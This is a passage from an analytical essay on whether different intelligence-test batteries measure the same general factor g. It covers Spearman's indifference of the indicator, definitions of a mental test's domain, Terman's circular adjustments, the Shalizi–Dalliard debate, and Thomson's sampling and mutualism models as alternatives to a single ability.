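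Narrowness looks like the better explanation. Using few tests makes a total less reliable, but a correlation between factors already allows for that, and c/w does not depend on *k*. An estimate from four tests may be imprecise, but there is no obvious reason why it should be too low. Similar content, however, lowers the correlation. If each of the four puzzles had a loading of 0.7 on *g* and about 0.58 on a skill that only these puzzles require, their common factor would correlate at 0.77 with *g*, the lowest value in the Dutch data. I did not derive these loadings from the seamen's scores, and other combinations would give the same result, so the example illustrates the explanation but does not confirm it.

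### Short batteries and single tests

Major drew batteries of two, four and eight tests at random from the Minnesota collection, added one further test at a time, and extracted a general factor from each combination. He then estimated how well each factor correlated with a true *g*. The estimates averaged 0.79, 0.88 and 0.92, and ranged from 0.65 to 0.89 for the smallest batteries. Nobody can observe a true *g*, so these figures also come from the correlations between tests. The one-factor model gives similar values of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.91 for three, five and nine tests with loadings of 0.6.

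A test's loading also depended somewhat on the other tests in the battery. A test of numerical ability had higher loadings in a battery that contained two other tests involving numbers. Results also varied with the statistical method. Factor analysis attributed about 40 percent of the variance to the general factor, while the first principal component accounted for about 52 percent. In the four-test batteries, a test of visual memory had an average loading of 0.44 by principal components and 0.31 or 0.32 by the other two methods.

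Major concluded that general factors from small batteries without broad factors are not accurate enough for theoretical research, especially when the researcher uses principal components. Major, Johnson and Bouchard (2011) later published an article with the same main title and wrote in its subtitle that small, single-factor models "do not adequately represent g".

Some researchers use a single test, usually Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people pick the figure that continues a pattern. Its loading on *g* in the Minnesota data was 0.67, although it is reputed to have the highest loading of any test. Eleven of the other 41 tests had higher loadings. The highest were for a test of working out relationships from a family tree (0.85) and the three vocabulary tests (0.81 to 0.82). The researchers had shown the matrices on slides without a time limit, which may have affected the result.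 A loading of 0.67 means that *g* accounts for about 45 percent of the variance in the scores, and the rest comes from other abilities and error. Raven's matrices are therefore reasonable to include in a battery, but a poor replacement for one.

### A possible second general factor

Vocabulary and general knowledge tests tend to have the highest *g* loadings of any individual tests. Among broad factors, however, fluid reasoning usually has the closest relationship to *g*, often so close that researchers cannot distinguish the two statistically. In *More than "just 1 g"?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) call this the general intelligence paradox and argue that there are two general factors.

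The two findings are compatible because, in these models, a test's loading on *g* is the test's loading on its broad factor multiplied by that factor's loading on *g*. For example, if a matrix test loads 0.65 on fluid reasoning and fluid reasoning loads 1.00 on *g*, the matrix test loads 0.65 on *g*. If a vocabulary test loads 0.90 on crystallised knowledge and crystallised knowledge loads 0.85 on *g*, the vocabulary test loads about 0.77 on *g*.

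Sarraf and colleagues argue that reasoning tests measure their own broad factor so poorly because fluid reasoning combines working memory, attention and abstraction, and no single test can make heavy demands on all three without becoming too hard for most people. A vocabulary test only has to sample what somebody has learned. An older explanation, investment theory, is that people acquire knowledge by applying their fluid reasoning, so a large vocabulary is a sign of good reasoning in the past. Sarraf and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak, and cite a developmental study by Ferrer and McArdle that did not support it.

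They propose two general factors. One is reflective, meaning that it causes the scores, and belongs mainly to fluid reasoning. The other is formative, meaning that it summarises the combined effects of many separate influences, and belongs mainly to crystallised knowledge. They report that tests of knowledge form a more tightly connected network than tests of reasoning. They also pooled four large genetic studies and found stronger direct genetic effects on the knowledge tests, which they interpret as a "weak but discriminable" sign of the second factor.

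The pattern of loadings gives little support to a second factor, since the use of narrow reasoning tests already explains it. The proposal therefore depends on the network and genetic results, where the researchers themselves describe the signal as weak. Even if they are right, the first premise would probably hold. They expect the two factors to overlap extensively, so batteries that mix knowledge with reasoning should still rank people similarly. But the third premise would be weakened, because those similar rankings would reflect a blend of two variables.

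### What agreement means for one person

Most people see their results on these tests as a single score, and a correlation between factors is a poor guide to how far they can rely on that score. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* gives a typical correlation of around 0.8 between full-scale scores on different IQ tests, but cites no source. The one-factor estimate for the Minnesota totals was about 0.9.

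If scores on both tests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the tests. When r is 0.9, this is 6.7 points. The table gives some consequences.

| Correlation between two IQ tests | Two random people come out in the same order on both | A person's scores differ by more than 10 points | People above 130 on the first test who are above 130 on the second |
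|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 3.5% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 86% | 14% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 29% | 43% |

A correlation of 0.9 is very high for psychology, but the two tests still give one person in seven IQ scores more than 10 points apart. The last column matters most in practice. If a school admits children with an IQ above 130 to a special programme, the choice of test changes the outcome for many of them, even though either test would be good enough for a researcher comparing the averages of large groups.

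Some of these differences are measurement error, but others are real. Johnson and colleagues warned against treating everything outside *g* as noise, because the narrower abilities also correlate from one battery to another and tests can measure them about as reliably as *g*. Someone with a large vocabulary and a poor sense of space will score higher on a battery that favours words than on one that favours spatial tasks, without either score being wrong.

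Spearman's indifference of the indicator therefore holds quite well for rank order, provided that the batteries are broad and are used to compare people within a group. The evidence comes entirely from human groups. The formula for the agreement between totals applies to any collection of test takers, but *c* and *w* are averages over particular people and may differ in another population. Researchers also chose which tests to include. Johnson and colleagues, for example, left a test of aesthetic judgment out of the Minnesota analysis because they did not consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability.

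## How the selection of tests brings a definition back in

Johnson and colleagues relied on their own judgment, not on a correlation, when they decided that aesthetic judgment was not directly relevant to cognitive ability. Anyone who puts together a test battery has to make similar decisions. According to the second premise, psychologists can make these decisions without first defining intelligence. They may still define "mental test", since otherwise a test of running speed might count as one. The premise fails only if that definition depends on an idea of what intelligence is.

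Spearman separated cognition from feeling and striving in the first pages of *The Abilities of Man*, before he discussed any correlations. His example is the scene in *Oliver Twist* where Fagin beats Oliver for trying to run away. Fagin sees the boy, remembers the escape and foresees better obedience, which is cognition. His anger, his wish to punish and his seizing of the club are feeling and striving. The book is mainly about cognition. Spearman knew the objection that nobody can separate these aspects of a single person, and he replied that every science has to take its subject apart before putting it back together. That is a fair reply, but it means he set courage and persistence apart from ability for reasons that had nothing to do with correlations.

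### Spearman's laws of cognition

Spearman also had a theory of how people think, which he published in 1923, and he presented the 1927 book as its application to individual differences. Jensen (1998) sets out the theory's three laws in *The g Factor*. The first is that people are directly aware of what they experience and of themselves experiencing it. The second, the eduction (drawing out) of relations, is that a person who has two things in mind tends to see how they are related. The third, the eduction of correlates, is that a person who has one thing and a relation in mind tends to think of whatever stands in that relation to it.

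An analogy item such as "glove is to hand as sock is to what?" requires both kinds of eduction. The person compares "glove" with "hand" and finds the relation "is worn on" (the second law), then applies that relation to "sock" to get "foot" (the third law). Someone who notices only that gloves and hands both have fingers has also found a relation, but applying it to "sock" doesn't produce an answer. Everyone taking the test must also know what the words mean. Spearman called the things to be related "fundaments" and considered a test suitable only for people already familiar with them. Jensen points out that a good reasoning test in Tamil would be useless for a typical American.

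Spearman compared the loadings of about 100 tests taken by schoolchildren. Completing patterns of figures had a loading of 0.94 and verbal analogies 0.83, while counting groups of dots had 0.14 and crossing out numbers 0.12. He concluded that the tests with the highest loadings required the most eduction, especially with abstract material. He then designed a test to fit the theory, with eight abstract figures in a three-by-three grid and a gap for the ninth. His student John Raven and the geneticist Lionel Penrose developed it into Raven's Progressive Matrices.

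In some later accounts, the indifference of the indicator means that the choice of test is unimportant only among tests that satisfy these laws. As Spearman worded it, the principle requires only that the tests correlate equally with *g*, and the laws describe which tests turn out to be good. When the laws instead determine which tests are allowed, a theory of thinking becomes part of the measurement.

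Spearman's version still partly has the problem, because a tester needs a collection of tests to extract *g* from before calculating any test's correlation with it. If he had started with tapping, dot-counting, crossing out numbers and racing through mazes, the common factor might have been closer to speed, and the puzzles with figures might have had low loadings on it. The laws give a reason to prefer the other collection, though one that comes from an idea of what thinking is.

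Spearman also had to decide what counted as a separate test. According to Jensen, he took care never to include two tests so alike that they would share something besides *g*. Three tests of pitch, for example, would have produced a factor for pitch. When Burt found additional factors among his tests of arithmetic and of language, Spearman objected that Burt had used the same test more than once under different names. Burt thought that long division and adding fractions were different enough to count separately. They could not settle this from the correlations, because they disagreed about whether a high correlation was a sign of a new factor or of a badly chosen battery.

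### Three ways to mark out the domain

Jensen tried to define a mental test without mentioning intelligence. He starts with any voluntary act that other people can observe or a machine can record, such as answering "four" or jumping a hurdle. The act shows an ability if the person can repeat it more reliably than chance would allow, if it carries over to similar tasks, and if there is an objective standard for how well it was done, meaning one on which observers agree. A stopwatch provides such a standard, and so does a panel of judges whose marks for figure skating or singing agree closely enough.

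He then separates mental abilities from physical ones in two steps:

- Performance must not depend essentially on one particular sense or set of muscles. A blind person can hear a vocabulary question, and somebody who cannot speak can point to the answer.
- Among people without serious sensory or motor handicaps, the ability should not correlate significantly with sharpness of the senses, strength, endurance, agility or dexterity. If it does, the researcher includes it in a factor analysis of many varied abilities and rejects it if its largest loading is on a "physical" factor.

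Running speed fails both steps, so Jensen can exclude it without appealing to common sense about what is mental. His definition is also silent about reasoning, learning and adaptation. (He did keep the word "intelligence" for comparisons between species, where it covers everything from perception to problem solving, and held that all biologically normal people have the same intelligence in that sense.)

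Jensen claims that it is not circular to find that mental abilities correlate, because his definition is "completely independent" of whether they do. This is slightly too strong. Spearman's first study found that children with keener senses also ranked higher for intelligence. If that is true in general, many plainly mental abilities will correlate with sharpness of the senses in a large enough sample, and factor analysis will be needed to classify them as mental or physical. Its result depends on which other tests are included and on somebody's judgment that a factor should be called "physical". Still, an ability that correlated with nothing at all would count as mental under Jensen's rules, and would be an exception to the positive manifold. He says that he has never found one. The finding could therefore have turned out otherwise, which matters most for his argument.

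Louis Guttman, a statistician and social psychologist in Jerusalem, wanted to define the domain through the test items. On his account, an item belongs if a rule determines which answers are correct, so that a tester can order the answers from right to wrong. He was a critic of Jensen's, and in *The Irrelevance of Factor Analysis for the Study of Group Differences* (Guttman, 1992) he disputed Spearman's factor theory and what Jensen had built on it. Roskam and Ellis (1992), in *Commentary on Guttman*, found that article controversial but thought highly of his insistence on "facet design" as a way of defining a domain. Facet design means listing in advance how items can differ, such as whether they use words, numbers or figures, so that anyone can see which kinds a battery lacks.

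Guttman's rule is simpler than Jensen's and needs no factor analysis, but it assumes more about what intelligence is. It treats intelligent performance as getting things right, much as Thorndike's definition did. Anyone who thinks intelligence also includes posing a good question, or writing something nobody has thought of before, will disagree with the boundary it sets.

A third approach leaves the decision to experts. Humphreys (1994), in *Intelligence From the Standpoint of a (Pragmatic) Behaviorist*, defines intelligence as the size of a person's intellectual repertoire at a given time, and "intellectual" by consensus among researchers in the field. The correlations between elements of the repertoire then help to refine the concept. Flynn (1994) thought Humphreys's theory ingenious but called the definition circular. It is certainly circular if we can recognise researchers in the field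 only by already knowing what intelligence is. Humphreys could avoid this by defining the researchers as people who publish in certain journals. But those people must have some idea of what they mean when they call a task intellectual, and that idea serves as a definition even if nobody writes it down.

Jensen (1994), in *Humphreys's "Behavioral Repertoire" an Epiphenomenon of g*, accepted Humphreys's empirical claims but not his definition of intelligence as something acquired. In his 1998 book he added that psychologists lack a consensus about what is intellectual. They may agree more than he allowed. By his own account of the 1921 symposium, the contributors could not agree on a definition but did agree implicitly that intelligence had to do with higher mental processes and not with sensation. People often find it easier to agree on examples than on definitions, although the testers Spearman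 surveyed could not even agree on whether to include memory.

### Pitch, people, chess and stories

The table applies the three definitions to some difficult cases. The entries follow from the definitions and are not the psychologists' own verdicts.

| | Jensen: an objective standard, and not sensory or motor | Guttman: a rule for correct answers | Humphreys: what researchers agree is intellectual |
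|---|---|---|---|
| Telling which of two tones is higher | Doubtful, because it depends on hearing | In | Probably out today |
| Judging what other people feel or will do | In, if judges agree on the scores | In only where a rule settles the answer | Disputed |
| Chess | In | In | Probably in |
| Creative writing | In, if judges agree on the scores | Out, apart from grammar and spelling | Disputed |

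Pitch is the most awkward case because it was one of Spearman's original examples. It fails Jensen's first step, since comparing two tones by touch or sight would be a different task. Yet its loading on *g* in Spearman's data was 0.67, slightly higher than music's. According to Jensen, this suggested to Spearman that *g* reflected something more basic than school learning. The consensus has also changed. Francis Galton, who founded the study of individual differences in the nineteenth century, thought that simple tests of the senses and of reaction time were the best measure of general ability.

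Everyone agrees that chess takes intelligence, but hardly any battery includes it. Most people in a norm group have not practised it, so it fails Spearman's requirement of familiar materials. That is a sensible reason to leave it out, but it means that a battery samples only the mental abilities that a tester can examine quickly in people without special training. Binet had studied expert chess players in the 1890s, before he devised his scale. According to Akbay, Binet's case studies of exceptional talent showed how varied human abilities are and how poorly a simple ranking describes them.

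Whether disagreements like these affect the scores depends on how the disputed abilities correlate with the undisputed ones. Suppose that a battery has ten tests and a critic wants to add ten more from a new area. If the two sets produce totals with the same spread, and these totals correlate at ρ, then the old total correlates with the combined total at

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

The one-factor model implies a ρ of 0.85 for ten tests on each side with loadings of 0.6. The result is then 0.96, and the critic has changed very little. When ρ is 0.24, the result is 0.79, and many people will change rank. A tester can therefore leave the boundary vague if everything near it correlates strongly with everything inside. Only tests from outside the usual range can show whether it does.

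### Terman's adjustments and the thermometer

In practice, test makers did not apply any of these definitions. They tried out items, compared the results with what they expected, and changed the items whose results did not match. Akbay calls this circular process "degenerate bootstrapping".

His main example is Terman's adaptation of Binet's scale for American children. Terman and Childs tested almost 2,300 children, and Terman used the results of 905 from schools in a California district of average social status, leaving out the foreign-born. He added 40 items and removed those that were too hard or too easy, so that the average child of each age would score 100. The scores formed an almost symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution, and Terman concluded from this that no sharp line separated "brightness" from "dullness".

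He had partly produced the bell shape himself. A test of mostly easy items bunches people near the top, a test of hard items bunches them near the bottom, and a suitable mixture gives something like a normal curve. By 1937, Terman and his co-author Maud Merrill recognised that they needed a scale with equal units to find out whether intelligence follows a normal curve, but could make one only by assuming that it does. They compared this to "lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps".

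In the first version, girls under 14 scored slightly higher than boys, and boys scored slightly higher after that age. For the 1937 revision, Terman and Merrill removed tests that they found less "fair" to one sex than to the other. Suppose girls score five points higher than boys on one kind of item, and boys score five points higher than girls on another. A test with more items of the first kind will put girls ahead, and a test with equal numbers of each will show no difference. Both tests might be equally good at ranking girls against other girls and boys against other boys. But once the tester has balanced the items, the equal averages reflect a decision about what a fair test of intelligence should show, so they are no longer evidence that the sexes are equally intelligent.

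Terman set the adult limit for "feeble-mindedness" at a mental age of 11, or an IQ of 68. Akbay reports that his evidence for this limit was that skilled professionals mostly scored above it, while unskilled workers fell below it more often. Terman therefore took a difference between occupations as a sign that the test worked, although he treated a difference between the sexes as a fault in the items. There may be good reasons for treating the two differently, but those reasons must come from beliefs about who is intelligent.

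Validation was often circular too. In 1919 Terman cited the agreement between examiners who gave the same test, which shows that a score is repeatable, not that it measures intelligence. He and Merrill then judged the 1937 revision by its agreement with the original. Wechsler asked how school progress could confirm a test meant to improve on teachers' opinions, but then relied on much the same evidence for his own scale.

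Akbay contrasts this with the history of the thermometer. In an early thermoscope, trapped air expanded when warmed and pushed a column of liquid along a tube. But the tube was open to the atmosphere, so the reading also depended on air pressure, as Block and Dworkin noted in their criticism of IQ. Physicists could find the fault because they had another way to measure pressure and a theory of how air responds to it. Sealing the tube removed the error, and better readings helped improve the theory. Thermometers that work on different principles, such as the expansion of mercury and the resistance of a wire, provided further checks because they were unlikely to share a fault.

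Intelligence testing has had some corrections of this kind. Wechsler thought that the Stanford–Binet, Terman's version of the scale, depended too much on language and would wrongly classify people as deficient if their first language was not English, so he added tests that needed fewer words. This was an improvement, and his reason for it did not depend on the scores, since he already believed that a person could be intelligent and speak poor English. The difference from thermometry is that this belief came from the ordinary idea of intelligence, and testers have not replaced that idea with an accepted theory of what a score measures.

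The circularity also affects some conclusions more than others. Changing the mixture of easy and hard items stretches one part of the scale and compresses another, but mostly leaves people in the same order. Balancing the sexes' scores changes the two groups' averages but need not change the order within each group much. Neither adjustment could have made vocabulary scores correlate with jigsaw scores. Checking tests against teachers' estimates is more serious, because it can remove whole kinds of ability that schools do not reward. Still, children's results on Piaget's conservation tasks and Wechsler's tests were closely related even though the two look nothing alike, so Akbay goes too far in writing that two tests with the same factors show only that their contents are similar.

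### Did testers choose tests because they correlate?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a more damaging account of how psychologists select tests. In his essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), he argues that when variables all correlate positively with one another, it is trivial to find that each also correlates with a weighted sum of them all. In passages quoted in the online essay *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, he writes that tests correlate positively "because that's how we design tests", so finding a general factor in them is like listing large square numbers and discovering that none is prime. He guesses that by now no test could be accepted as an intelligence test unless it correlated well with Wechsler's, even if it required a lot of intelligence in the ordinary sense.

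When every correlation in a table is positive, factor analysis will produce a first factor on which all the tests have positive loadings. This is a mathematical fact, and both sides accept it. They disagree about where the positive correlations come from.

Selecting tests by their correlation with an established score can encourage positive correlations between them. Suppose testers accept two new tests because each correlates 0.6 with the established score. If the tests have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But selection does not guarantee a positive correlation. The parts of the tests unrelated to the established score can be negatively correlated, which can bring the correlation between the tests as low as 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. To rule out a negative correlation, testers would have to require each test to correlate above about 0.71 with the established score.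 Shalizi's explanation is therefore possible, but whether it is true depends on how people built the batteries.

Dalliard's reply cites test batteries whose designers did not want a general factor. The best example is the 1989 revision of the Woodcock–Johnson. Its designers regarded *g* as a statistical artefact and meant the results to describe nine separate broad abilities. All 406 correlations between its 29 tests were nevertheless positive, from 0.05 to 0.73. When Carroll reanalysed the data, the general factor accounted for 59 percent of the variance that the tests shared through common factors, more than the nine narrower factors combined. The usual figure of 40 to 50 percent is a share of all variance, so the two are not comparable. Most of the tests loaded more highly on *g* than on the ability they were supposed to measure.

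Similarly, Louis Thurstone announced seven independent "primary mental abilities" in the 1930s, but Spearman and Hans Eysenck then showed that they were not independent in his own data. J. P. Guilford, who proposed as many as 160 abilities, reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations between diverse tests were indistinguishable from zero. His subjects were mostly university students, who differ less in ability than the general population does. Dalliard cites a reanalysis by Alliger in which all the correlations became positive after corrections for this narrower range of ability and other distortions. The corrected correlations are less direct evidence, because they estimate what Guilford would have found among other people.

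These cases are good evidence against the charge that psychologists built the positive correlations into their tests on purpose. Thurstone and Guilford would have welcomed abilities that did not correlate, and they had every reason to keep tests that showed them. The makers of the Woodcock–Johnson did not need a general factor either. If uncorrelated mental tests were easy to devise, one of these researchers would probably have done so.

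The reply is weaker against the suspicion that psychologists choose similar kinds of tests whatever their theories. As Dalliard acknowledges, the Woodcock–Johnson inherited several tests from an earlier edition that was not hostile to *g*. Its overall score also correlated only about 0.65 with the Stanford–Binet and Wechsler scores. He considers 0.8 typical and attributes the lower figure to a sample with a narrow range of ability. People who disagreed about *g* still agreed enough about what a cognitive test looks like to use vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and memory for lists, so their results are evidence about tests of that kind.

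Dalliard also objects that Shalizi has not named a test that requires intelligence but is uncorrelated with the others. This would be a fair challenge if Shalizi had said that such tests exist, but he said that psychologists would not accept one. If he is right, the absence of such a test from the literature proves little. The Piagetian tasks are evidence against Shalizi, however, since nobody had selected them for agreement with IQ.

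Dalliard then writes that the only way to deny the positive manifold is to redefine intelligence so that it includes skills "with little intellectual content". To apply this rule, a tester needs to know what intellectual content is. If a critic finds an ability that does not correlate with the others, the defender needs a reason other than the missing correlation to decide whether it belongs to the domain. Jensen's definition provides such a reason for excluding dancing and athletics, because they depend on the muscles. Without a definition of that kind, a defender could call any exception unintellectual, and no test result could count against the positive manifold.

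### Sternberg's and Gardner's wider domains

Robert Sternberg and Howard Gardner proposed the best-known extensions of the domain. They argue that the usual tests leave out much of what intelligence is, though, as Serpico explains, neither disputes the positive manifold.

Sternberg accepts that conventional tests measure analytical intelligence, but his theory adds creative and practical intelligence, which he considers equally important and independent of it. He built tests for all three, so others could check the claim of independence, and the results counted against it. In a reanalysis by Nathan Brody that Dalliard describes, the three abilities correlated strongly with one another and with Raven's test. The creative test predicted measures of creativity no better than the analytical test did, and the analytical test predicted practical outcomes better than the practical test did. Sternberg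 attributed the correlations to the similar format of his tests. A shared format can raise correlations, but it does not explain why the practical test predicted practical outcomes less well than the analytical test.

Serpico reports more favourable evidence that tests by Sternberg and his colleagues help to predict academic and professional achievement beyond what IQ predicts, whereas Brody found little such advantage. But an ability need not be independent of *g* to be useful. If two tests each correlate 0.4 with later success and 0.6 with each other, either one alone accounts for 16 percent of the variance in success, and the two together account for 20 percent. A school might well want the extra four percentage points, even though the second test measures much of the same thing as the first.

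Gardner's list is longer and harder to check. IQ tests already cover three of his intelligences, the linguistic, logical-mathematical and visual-spatial, and tests of those clearly correlate. He also lists musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal, intrapersonal and naturalistic intelligence. One of his criteria for a separate intelligence is that brain damage can impair it and spare the others. This is evidence that the abilities depend on partly different tissue, but they can still correlate across people, just as people with long legs tend to have long arms even though a person can lose a leg and keep both arms.

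Serpico notes that few standardised tests exist for the intelligences Gardner added, so there is little direct evidence of how they correlate with *g*. At the preparatory school Spearman studied, the boys' music ranking had a *g* loading of 0.65, which is about average for a mental test. This suggests that musical ability is far from independent of *g*, though the group was tiny and the ranking came from the school.

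The interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligences matter more for the second premise. They concern understanding other people and oneself, two of the areas that Spearman admitted in 1927 he had not covered when he argued that *g* was present everywhere. Jensen would include them if judges could agree on how to score them, Guttman would include only the questions with a right answer, and Humphreys would rely on his colleagues' opinion. A tester may have a good practical reason to leave them out, since they are hard to measure, but cannot cite a low correlation with *g* until somebody has tested them. Until then, whether they belong in the domain depends on what the tester thinks intelligence is.

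## Whether the correlations show a single ability

Even if psychologists agreed on which tests belong in a battery, they could still disagree about why the scores correlate. According to the third premise, different batteries rank people in almost the same order because all the tests measure one variable. A single cause would have this effect, but the realist has to infer the cause from the correlations, and several other causes can produce the same correlations.

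### Thomson's dice

Spearman thought he had ruled out the alternatives to a general factor. He reasoned that without one, tests that shared a group factor such as verbal ability would correlate highly, and other pairs would hardly correlate at all. The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, objected that this is true only if group factors never overlap. One factor might enter into tests *a*, *b* and *c*, for example, and another into *c*, *d* and *e*.

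Thomson made his case with dice, to keep psychology out of the argument. Each "test" was a set of dice and the score was their total. Some dice stayed on the table and counted towards more than one test. If two tests have *l* dice in common, and the first adds *m* dice of its own and the second *k*, their scores correlate at

r = l / √((l + m)(l + k))

Thomson designed ten tests from 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards one test only. The other 36 each counted towards between two and five tests, so the design contained nothing close to a general factor. Two of the tests used 20 and 21 dice, with 5 in common, so their expected correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and treated the totals as marks. Spearman's criterion for a general factor was that the columns of the correlation table should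 themselves correlate at about 1, after a correction for error. For the dice, the corrected correlation was 1.04, or 1.01 on a stricter version of the criterion.

A class larger than 36 would not have helped much, because the expected correlations differed by only 0.016, on average, from those of a similar set of tests that did have a general factor. Thomson calculated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects even to begin to tell the two sets apart. Spearman compared the experiment to prearranged cards and coins. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but replied that Spearman's calculations could not show whether the mind had a similar arrangement. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, since the mathematics did not settle whether it existed.

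In later versions Thomson dropped the careful design. He supposed that the mind contains a large pool of independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. For example, the pool might contain 1,000 elements that vary independently from person to person, and three tests might use 64, 49 and 36 percent of them.

| Pair of tests | Elements in each | Expected number in common | Correlation |
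|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 640 and 490 | 313.6 | 313.6 / √(640 × 490) = 0.56 |
| First and third | 640 and 360 | 230.4 | 230.4 / √(640 × 360) = 0.48 |
| Second and third | 490 and 360 | 176.4 | 176.4 / √(490 × 360) = 0.42 |

These are the correlations that a single *g* produced in the earlier example, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In general, if two tests use the proportions p₁ and p₂ of the pool, their expected correlation is √p₁ × √p₂, so the square root of the proportion acts as a loading. Adding a fourth test made the earlier check on the one-factor model stricter, but the correlations here will still satisfy Spearman's equalities if a fourth test is added.

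The elements need not be general. Ten tests that each use 36 percent of the pool will correlate at 0.36 with one another, as if each had a loading of 0.6 on *g*, but only about one element in 27,000 will be used in all ten. If a tester builds two such batteries from the same pool, their totals will correlate at about 0.85, as they would if *g* were a single cause. The close agreement between real batteries therefore does not favor Spearman's explanation over Thomson's.

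In this model, *g* can still measure the sum of all the elements. A test that uses 360 of the 1,000 elements correlates with that sum at 360 / √(360 × 1,000), or 0.6. Eysenck (1987), a critic of the theory, quotes a description of *g* as a hypothetical test that requires every component of the mind. Two people with the same sum can have hardly any strengths in common.

### Objections to the sampling model

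Shalizi ran a modern version on a computer for *g, a Statistical Myth*. He simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities and eleven tests, each drawing on 232 to 882 of those abilities. A single factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance, and a standard statistical check did not reject the one-factor model. That share was unusually high, since the average was 29 percent when he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new tests.

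Shalizi regards the model's good fit to a single factor as its biggest fault, because real batteries such as Wechsler's do not fit one. Smaller pools within the main one, which Thomson allowed for, would probably fix this. If verbal tests drew mostly on one smaller pool and spatial tests on another, the tests would form group factors.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises more serious difficulties that Eysenck and Jensen raised for the sampling theory. A test's loading should depend on how much of the pool it uses, yet some very narrow tests have high loadings. Searching a display and searching one's memory seem unrelated but correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem similar but correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the others, although damage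 to elements that many tests share should impair performance on all of them. In *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests* (1987), Willerman and Bailey considered the theory probably wrong because the evidence suggested that some correlated abilities are anatomically or functionally independent.

The evidence from brain damage is hard to explain with Thomson's theory, but it is no easier to explain if *g* is a single process in the brain. The evidence about particular pairs of tests is weaker, because nobody can see which elements a test uses, so a defender of Thomson can always suppose that two tests share more or fewer elements than they appear to. According to Tredoux (2025), who defends Spearman, Jensen thought Thomson's theory too vague to refute directly.

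Tredoux argues that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. If any bond can contribute to any test, then each bond is a small piece of general ability, and the proportion of bonds a test uses is equivalent to its loading on *g*. This is a fair criticism of the random version, but not of the dice, since no die entered into more than half the tests. The theories still differ, because if *g* is the sum of thousands of parts that vary independently, there is no single property of the brain for researchers to find. Thomson was irritated when people took him to mean only that *g* was composite, and said that its causes were "an inextricable tangle".

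Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, worked out how to fit a modern version of Thomson's model to test scores and concluded that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's but gives a radically different picture of how the brain works. Shalizi proposes a possible way to tell the two models apart in his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010). If one factor and chance error produced all the scores, people's average scores over many repetitions would lie along a straight line, whereas Thomson's model allows them to lie anywhere. But the specific abilities in Spearman's model would also move people off the line, because their effects do not average out over repetitions. The proposal could therefore rule out a theory that attributes everything apart from *g* to chance, but Spearman did not hold that theory.

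### Abilities that help one another

In Thomson's model, the tests correlate because they use some of the same elements. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that they can also correlate when they use entirely separate abilities, provided that the abilities help one another to develop. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make more efficient use of memory. They call this mutualism, after the ecological term for species that benefit one another, and adapted their equation from models of animal populations:

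dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

Here x_i is a person's level of ability *i*, and dx_i/dt is the speed at which it grows. The first term describes how the ability would develop by itself, with a growth rate a_i and a limit K_i set by the person's resources for that ability, such as the size of the relevant neural system. Growth speeds up at first, then slows as x_i approaches K_i. The second term adds the effect of all the other abilities. M_ij is how strongly ability *j* speeds the growth of ability *i*, and the effect increases with the level of both.

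Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero, which happens when

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

So an ability ends at its own limit plus whatever help it receives. The starting levels and growth rates have dropped out.

In their main simulation, Van der Maas and colleagues gave 1,000 imaginary people 16 abilities each. The resources were uncorrelated, and every M_ij was 0.05. When the abilities had stopped growing, the correlations between them were close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. A little algebra shows why. With these settings the final level is

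x_i = (K_i + 0.2T) / 1.05

where T is the sum of the person's 16 resources. Every ability contains the same T, and this gives an expected correlation of 0.51. When the researchers set all the M_ij to zero, the correlations disappeared.

T is only a sum, although it looks rather like a general factor because it is one number that affects every ability. Nobody can change it except by changing one of its parts. One person may have a high T because of an excellent memory, another because of a gift for language and a third because they have no particular weakness. Van der Maas and colleagues regard this as the fundamental difference between T and *g*, since under the theory of *g*, people with the same general ability have the same amount of one thing.

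The model can also reproduce the hierarchy of abilities. When the researchers divided the 16 abilities into four groups and set the help to 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups, they found four group factors and a general factor above them. The correlations can stay positive even if some abilities hinder each other, as when practising one takes time from the other.

But the model's results depend heavily on the amount of help. In the version with equal help, reducing M_ij from 0.05 to 0.02 lowers the expected correlation from 0.51 to 0.07, and raising it to about 0.067 makes the abilities grow without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge the problem of unlimited growth and mention that random disturbances can prevent it. Still, nobody has measured these quantities in people, so it is hard to tell whether suitable values are likely.

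They also cite evidence about development, but most of it does not favour mutualism over a single cause. Nancy Bayley found in 1949 that performance in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with performance at 18. The mutualism model accounts for this because starting levels do not affect final ones. But the researchers' version representing *g*, which has correlated resources and no mutual help, accounts for it too. As people age, the general factor only strengthens in the *g* version, whereas it can strengthen and then weaken under mutualism. However, more than fifty studies of such changes had produced contradictory results.

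### Process overlap theory

In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which builds on Thomson's model. They agree with Thomson that each test requires several processes, but do not think those processes are a random sample. Executive processes, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind, contribute to a wide range of tests. Other processes are specific to one kind of material, such as words or space. Tests with different content therefore correlate mainly because they share executive processes, while tests with similar content also share specific ones.

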